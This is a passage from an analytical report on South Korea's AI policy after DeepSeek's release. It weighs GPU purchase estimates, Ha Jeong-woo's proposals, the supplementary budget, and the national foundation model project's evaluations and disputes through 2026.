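| Model or estimate | GPUs and time | GPU-hours | Compared with V3's counted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG's 32B model | 512 for 120 days | 1.5 million | 0.5 times |
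| DeepSeek V3 | 2,048 for 57 days | 2.8 million | 1 |
| Head of Upstage, per company | 1,000 for about ten months | 7.3 million | 2.6 times |
| National AI Committee, per company | 2,000 for half a year | 8.8 million | 3 times |
| Upstage's technology chief, for all companies together | 15,000 for two years | 263 million | 94 times |

The committee's allowance would cover one training run like V3's, plus about twice that much computing for experiments. Lee's estimate of 15,000 GPUs is far higher, though the gap would narrow if several companies shared them. The estimates vary so widely that they give little support to any particular number, and most of the people who made them hoped to receive the chips.

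### The matched purchase and Naver's interest

Ha suggested on 4 February that if the state could not pay for everything, companies could buy 5,000 GPUs and the government another 5,000 to 10,000, giving AI companies or consortiums up to 15,000 to use. At 50 million won each, the government's GPUs would cost 250 to 500 billion won, or up to twice that with networking. Because public money was involved, he said, the companies should release the resulting models openly for other Korean firms to use free of charge.

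On 18 February he added that the state should give large numbers of GPUs to a few companies instead of small numbers to many. This makes technical sense because a large model needs thousands of chips working together. But any short list of Korean companies able to use them would have included Naver. Naver also stood to gain from hosting the chips, because it rents out GPUs through its cloud business. Bizhankook later reported that Naver had joined a consortium bidding for the National AI Computing Center.

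Open release addresses part of this objection. If Naver trained a model on public chips and then published it, a start-up could build on the model without owning a large cluster, and Naver's competitors could use it too. Naver would still keep the engineers who had learned to train it. It could profit from giving the model away, because customers need GPUs to run it and Naver rents out GPUs. As reported, Ha's proposal also didn't specify which models a company would have to release or how soon, so a company might have withheld its best one.

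In its follow-up plan of 15 April 2025, the government proposed an incentive instead of Ha's condition. Teams developing a national model would have to contribute less of their own money depending on their size and whether they released their work openly.

On 28 July the science ministry chose Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao to buy and run the GPUs. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, and NHN to Secure GPUs with 1.5 Trillion Won Budget* reported that the companies would use some of them for their own AI development. Naver was to buy 3,056 H200s and make 2,296 available to the state, leaving 760 for itself. The article does not mention any requirement to publish models trained on the companies' share.

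Ha had been the president's AI secretary for six weeks by then. The National Assembly had passed the budget before he took office, and the ministry chose the companies through public bidding and site inspections, according to *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. NHN received two and a half times as many GPUs as Naver, and NHN's were Nvidia's newer B200s. These facts don't suggest that Ha favoured his old employer, but Naver did benefit from the policy he had argued for while working there.

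### What the government pledged and paid for

The government had decided to buy GPUs before DeepSeek released V3. On 27 November 2024 it announced a 4 trillion won plan for a national AI computing centre, and officials said they would start buying GPUs before the centre opened, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to invest $2.86 bil. for new national AI computing center* (2024). The Asia Business Daily's *Kukim AI Special Committee "Securing Future Food Sources"* reported that by 10 January 2025, ten days before R1 appeared, lawmakers had argued at a meeting about the size of a GPU purchase proposed by Jeong Dong-young of the Democratic Party. At the same meeting, members of the ruling party called for a supplementary budget, extra spending during the fiscal year, to buy NPUs.

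After R1's release, the government brought forward its GPU targets. On 4 February, the day of Ha's first meeting, the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, said he wanted the 30,000 GPUs planned for 2030 by the end of 2026 or early 2027, with 15,000 in 2025 alone. On 17 February the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, reduced the 2025 target to 10,000. Three days later the National AI Committee adopted that target and added a supercomputer with about 8,000 GPUs for the first half of 2026. In its paper, the committee presented the "DeepSeek whirlwind" as an opportunity that warranted more public money.

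The committee expected 10,000 H100s to cost about 0.8 trillion won. By April the government was asking for 1.46 trillion won to buy GPUs, though it had not yet chosen the type, and the systems to run them together. On 1 May the science ministry announced that the National Assembly had approved 1.9067 trillion won for AI, 61.8 billion won more than the government had proposed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Supplementary Budget of 1.9 Trillion Won Finalized*.

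That article gives 1.6341 trillion won for buying 10,000 GPUs and lists another 172.3 billion for leasing 3,000 from private companies. The larger sum almost certainly includes the leases, because the two computing items in the April budget plan cover both the purchase and the leases and add up to exactly 1.6341 trillion. Subtracting the cost of the leases leaves the 1.46 trillion that the ministry awarded in July.

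The budget also assigned 213.6 billion won to the World Best LLM project, which later became the national foundation model project. Most of this was the same leasing money, and the rest was mainly for data. The project would not have started on this scale without the extra budget. A ministry official said in March that it was going ahead "on the premise of the supplementary budget", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Emphasizes Urgent Need for Supplementary Budget*.

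DeepSeek probably brought the purchase forward and made it easier to pass, but it was not the only reason. Netmanias' *Korea secures 1.9 Trillion KRW in Supplementary Budget for AI Sector* (2025) published the ministry's announcement in English, which listed DeepSeek alongside huge investments in the United States, the European Union and France. Ha's influence is harder to judge. On 5 February he had asked the state to fund 10,000 GPUs, the same number as in the purchase, but the head of Upstage had also named that figure.

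The 1.46 trillion won eventually bought about 13,000 GPUs, more than three-quarters of them B200s, at roughly 112 million won each. This was close to Ha's upper estimate of 100 million won with networking, but he had priced H100s, and these chips were better. The state could use about 10,500 of them, and the three companies kept the rest. The total was within the range Ha had proposed, but he had wanted companies to buy at least a third of the chips themselves. Instead, the supplementary budget paid for the chips, and the companies supplied the data-centre space.

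By June 2026 the 13,000 GPUs were going into use and the government had promised 260,000 by 2030, The Asia Business Daily reported. The promised total was about half of what Ha had once requested. On 8 September he called securing GPUs the most effective policy of the past year and said that start-up founders who had struggled with the cost and scarcity of chips were now extremely pleased (Money Today, 2026). He was judging a policy that he had asked for and then helped to run, but his account fits the earlier evidence of a shortage. We can't tell from it whether the chips produced competitive models.

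## The national foundation model project as a test of the argument

The national foundation model project comes closest to testing whether more GPUs would let skilled Korean teams do what DeepSeek did. The science ministry launched it in June 2025, the month Ha became the president's AI secretary. According to The Diplomat, officials had spent the first half of the year designing it under the working title "World Best LLM", so the plan was largely in place when Ha arrived.

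The project matched two of Ha's suggestions from February by giving GPUs to a small number of companies and aiming for an open model. Other developers had wanted much the same, so the ideas may not have come from him. At a press conference on 31 August 2026, Ha described the presidential AI office, where he had worked, as a staff body that plans the agenda and helps ministries coordinate. The science ministry ran the project. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had previously led LG AI Research, one of the competitors.

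Ha had left to run for parliament before the second evaluation in August 2026. 김 (2026) reported in *국가AI전략위, 독파모 3차 평가 참여하나…하정우 "과기부에 요청"* that after Ha returned, he told colleagues the ministry had run that evaluation almost alone and made some mistakes. He wanted his council to take part starting with the third evaluation. Ha deserves some credit for arguing for a project like this, but there is no sign that he designed it or chose the winners.

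### The teams and their GPUs

The ministry began with five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, which belongs to a games company. It planned to eliminate teams in successive evaluations until two remained. The Diplomat reported that the final model would be open to the whole Korean industry. *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니* (정, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the four teams then competing had posted technical material about their models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

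Bae told the National Assembly in October 2026 that each company had received about 1,000 GPUs, as 서 (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. The whole project had cost about 200 billion won by then, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 '독파모'…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). That is 25 times the 8 billion won reported for V3's training, but several teams shared the money, and each had to fund more than one training run.

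A team that used 1,000 GPUs for a full year would have about 8.8 million GPU-hours, three times what DeepSeek counted for V3. The allocation was also close to what the head of Upstage had apparently suggested in February 2025. By the developers' estimates, the teams had enough computing to build a model like V3.

The government had meant to provide far more through the 2.5 trillion won National AI Computing Center, but two tenders in a row failed to attract a private partner. The Diplomat attributes this to doubts about profit and to the state's demand for a 51 percent stake. Ha had proposed in February 2025 that companies and the state buy GPUs together. The failed tenders suggest companies were reluctant to share the cost, at least on terms that left the state in control.

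### The dispute over building "from scratch"

Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated in the first evaluation, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. The government wanted original models built "from scratch", and Naver Cloud failed because it did not meet the criteria. The ministry then opened another call for a replacement, but major companies announced they would not take part.

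In a column published in The Asia Business Daily a year after R1's release, a reporter blamed the ministry for the confusion. The reporter argued that companies did not know what counted as an original model, and that the emphasis on originality had damaged the reputation of open-source software throughout the industry. The reporter noted that DeepSeek had used other companies' open-source work to develop its models faster, and thought Korea would save time and money by doing the same.

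A developer can reuse another company's work by writing its own version of a published method, such as the expert routing in DeepSeek's papers, by building someone else's trained parameters into its model, or by training on a stronger model's outputs. The column doesn't distinguish between these. Ha's argument in February 2025 was mainly about learning from what DeepSeek had disclosed, which a ban on borrowed parameters doesn't prevent. Leaving aside the accusations of distillation, V3 would probably have passed such a rule, because DeepSeek trained its parameters itself. The small reasoning models that DeepSeek built from Alibaba's and Meta's models would have failed.

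The rule also fits Ha's case for sovereign AI. If the aim is to be able to build models, it makes sense to require teams to build them.

The rule fits much less well with Ha's claim that latecomers can compete cheaply. Borrowing a good component saves computation, and a team with 1,000 GPUs needs that saving more than a company with 100,000. If the column is right that uncertainty made companies wary of open source in general, the rule also discouraged the kind of learning Ha had recommended. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one opinion piece, but the rule did remove from the project the company whose models Ha had presented as proof of Korean skill.

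The ministry kept a minimum standard of independence in the second evaluation. After calls to check independence and usefulness more strictly, it raised the marks for these from 10 to 15, according to 서 (2026) in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

### Why the benchmark leader lost

The start-up Motif Technologies joined through the additional call. In August 2026 its model, Motif 3, scored 47 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The index combines nine tests of abilities such as coding, scientific reasoning and office work. Upstage came second with 37, so two start-ups finished ahead of SK Telecom and LG. LG, which had led the benchmarks in the first evaluation, came last.

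The ministry eliminated Motif five days later. It published every team's marks on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. The table uses the figures in 최, 안 and 서 (2026), *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, and adds the index scores.

| Team and model | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X-K2 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 35 |
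| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 37 |
| LG AI Research, K-Exaone 2.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 31 |
| Motif Technologies, Motif 3 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 47 |

The marks given by users, who were 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public, decided the result. On benchmarks and expert opinion alone, Motif would have come second with 51.7, just behind Upstage, and LG would have been eliminated with 50.1. The index counted for only 25 marks, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth about four marks. The other benchmark, from a Korean state agency, barely separated the teams, with a best mark of 13.4 out of 15 and an average of 13.05.

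Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung accepted that Motif had done strikingly well on the global benchmark but said it had done worse than the others on usability, as 정 (2026) reported in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. Usability is worth measuring, because developers can tune a model to a benchmark and still produce something people dislike using. But Motif was the project's best evidence that a small, skilled team can build a strong model with limited computing, and the government stopped supporting it.

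### How far behind the models are

The evaluation compared the Korean models with one another, so it doesn't show how far they are from DeepSeek. According to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*, the ministry said Motif had come close to the leading global companies on difficult tests of coding and agents. This claim covers only one model and some tests, and it comes from the ministry that funded the model.

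Officials were less optimistic when they asked for more money. In a briefing on 2 October, Ryu said it was unrealistic to aim to compete equally with the richest American companies. He thought Korea could aim for something close to the best Chinese models with about 5 trillion won from the state and a similar amount from private investors. He also said about 1,000 GPUs per company were not enough to keep up with the most capable models, as 안 (2026) reported in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. The Electronic Times reported a more ambitious target of surpassing the open models of Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Both targets imply the Korean models were still behind the best Chinese ones.

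In a Facebook post on 30 September, Bae cited Stanford University's AI Index, which counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, the third most after the United States and China. A day later Ha said that the project had raised Korea's ability to develop frontier AI to about third in the world. Both may be right, but a country can be third and still be far behind second. The number of notable models is also weak evidence of how good the best one is.

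The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls quickly, so the Korean models of August 2026 may well be better than DeepSeek's of January 2025. That would support the narrow claim that skilled latecomers can reach a strong level without American-scale spending. But Chinese developers also kept improving, and the Korean teams, with about 1,000 GPUs each, had not caught up with them.

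### A second project on a larger scale

The government kept the first project and proposed a separate one for frontier AI. A third evaluation in February 2027 will narrow the field from SK Telecom, Upstage and LG to the final two, according to ZDNet Korea. Ryu said the ministry was still considering whether to support those two in the way it had originally planned.

The new project would receive about 4.7 trillion won from the state, more than 23 times what the first had cost by September. The winning company or group would get at least 10,000 GPUs. Ryu said companies and experts agreed that Korea had to concentrate its resources. Ha had made the same point in February 2025, but Bae told parliament that he himself had proposed the frontier project, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*.

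Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the total at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors. That is more than DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round, but only about 2 percent of what the Stargate project planned to spend. Ha's claim that Korea could avoid American-style spending therefore holds up if Stargate is the standard, but looks weaker when compared with the 8 billion won that had made DeepSeek famous.

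By late October the ministry had not decided who would run the project or whether to set up a special company for it. 조 (2026) reported in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* that the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, but did not say whether the budget kept the full sum for frontier AI.

### The start-up founders' objections

Some founders had opposed the approach from the start. The Diplomat reported that they feared the policy would create a new technology *chaebol* (a Korean family-controlled conglomerate). Ha and Bae had led the language models of Naver and LG, and founders expected the state's money to go to those companies. The head of one start-up predicted that foreign AI companies and Korean software firms would join forces to compete with "the government's AI".

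The results only partly support this fear. Naver was among the first teams eliminated, and Upstage, a start-up, is still competing. LG survived with the lowest marks of the remaining three, but outside experts and ordinary users both rated its model highest. The frontier project raises the same problem on a larger scale. Bae told parliament that the ministry had first planned to give the project to the two final teams, then decided that handing 10,000 GPUs to a chosen company would look like favouritism. The ministry switched to a new open call and replaced grants with equity investment.

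The founders also argued that the money would do more good elsewhere. Most start-ups could not win a race to build the largest models, and they saw more profit in products for medicine, law and finance. They regarded the models that OpenAI and Anthropic rent out as cheap tools rather than a threat. Seo Yong-seok had similarly argued for applying AI in the industries where Korea was already strong.

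The government replied that a national model was a public good, an "AI highway" that every start-up could use. This is reasonable in principle, because one open model can serve thousands of companies and no single company has much reason to pay for it for the others. But start-ups benefit only if they choose it over the alternatives, and on this point the founders have the stronger argument so far. In *독파모와 프런티어 AI를 계속 가져가야 하는 다섯 가지 이유*, a column that defends the project, Lee Seung-hyun (2026) summarized the critics' case that American models are better and Chinese open-weight models are cheaper. ChatGPT had 23.45 million monthly users in Korea in April 2026. Bae himself wrote that many Korean workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models, and that the government should take this seriously.

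### Ha's position in 2026

When Ha returned to government at the end of August, he defended the goal more firmly than the project. According to Nam, he told reporters that the council should review "whether the national foundation model initiative remains viable" and how to narrow the gap with frontier models. He said Korea had to be able to make such models, whether through this project or another, and that it still did not have enough GPUs.

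His main reason was now export controls. In June the American government had restricted exports of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and Ha thought such controls could return at any time as AI became better at hacking. He argued that if Korea lost access to the best models, the gap would spread to almost every industry. He acknowledged that anyone content with foreign open models would see no need for a Korean frontier model.

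This is a better argument for domestic models than the cultural one, because it shows how dependence could be harmful even when foreign models are cheap and good. It also answers Seo's proposal that Korea rely on an American "AI umbrella". But a Korean model protects the country from such a cutoff only if it is better than whatever Korean companies could still get. If they lost access to an American model, they could still use Chinese open-weight models, and Korean models were not yet as good as the best Chinese ones. The danger Ha described is therefore a stronger reason for the larger frontier project than for the one he had helped to promote.

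On 8 September, he called GPU supply the past year's most effective policy but also said that Korea could not rely on the government alone. Money Today's *Ha Jeong-woo* reported that he pointed to Korean developers who had already put their models on OpenRouter for customers abroad. For a planned "AI for All" programme, he suggested that the state start with vouchers and that people who found the services useful later pay a small fee, perhaps 1,000 or 2,000 won. Together with his warning that day against leaving AI to the private sector, these remarks describe state support that starts an industry and then becomes less necessary. He did not explain how this would work for frontier models, whose developers need more money each year.

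He was more specific on 6 October, when an engineer at a large Korean company asked how the project's models could stay competitive. *하정우 부위원장 "독파모, 시험 점수 넘어 실제 선택받는 모델 돼야"* (김, 2026) reports that Ha said the government should also judge them by how often developers around the world chose them for agents and services. That would be a harder test than a panel of Korean users, since developers abroad have no reason to favour a Korean model. He also wanted companies to distil their large models into small ones that businesses could afford to run, and to supply the software that connects a model to other programs. Distilling from a Korean model would avoid dependence on a foreign one, but it requires a strong Korean model first. He stressed that these were personal suggestions rather than government policy.

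Two weeks later the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) placed Korea in the top group of its AI ranking for the first time, alongside the United States, China, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Japan. On 20 October Ha wrote on Facebook that the national strategy was producing results, and credited the model project, the GPUs and the investment in the industry. The ranking is weak evidence that the strategy was working. BCG assesses how exposed a country's economy is to AI and how prepared it is to use AI, and it praised Korea for its ability to develop models and its large public investment. A country can therefore rank higher by spending more, before anyone knows whether the spending has worked. BCG had also added measures of computing and domestic model development that year, which probably helped Korea because it had just spent money on both.
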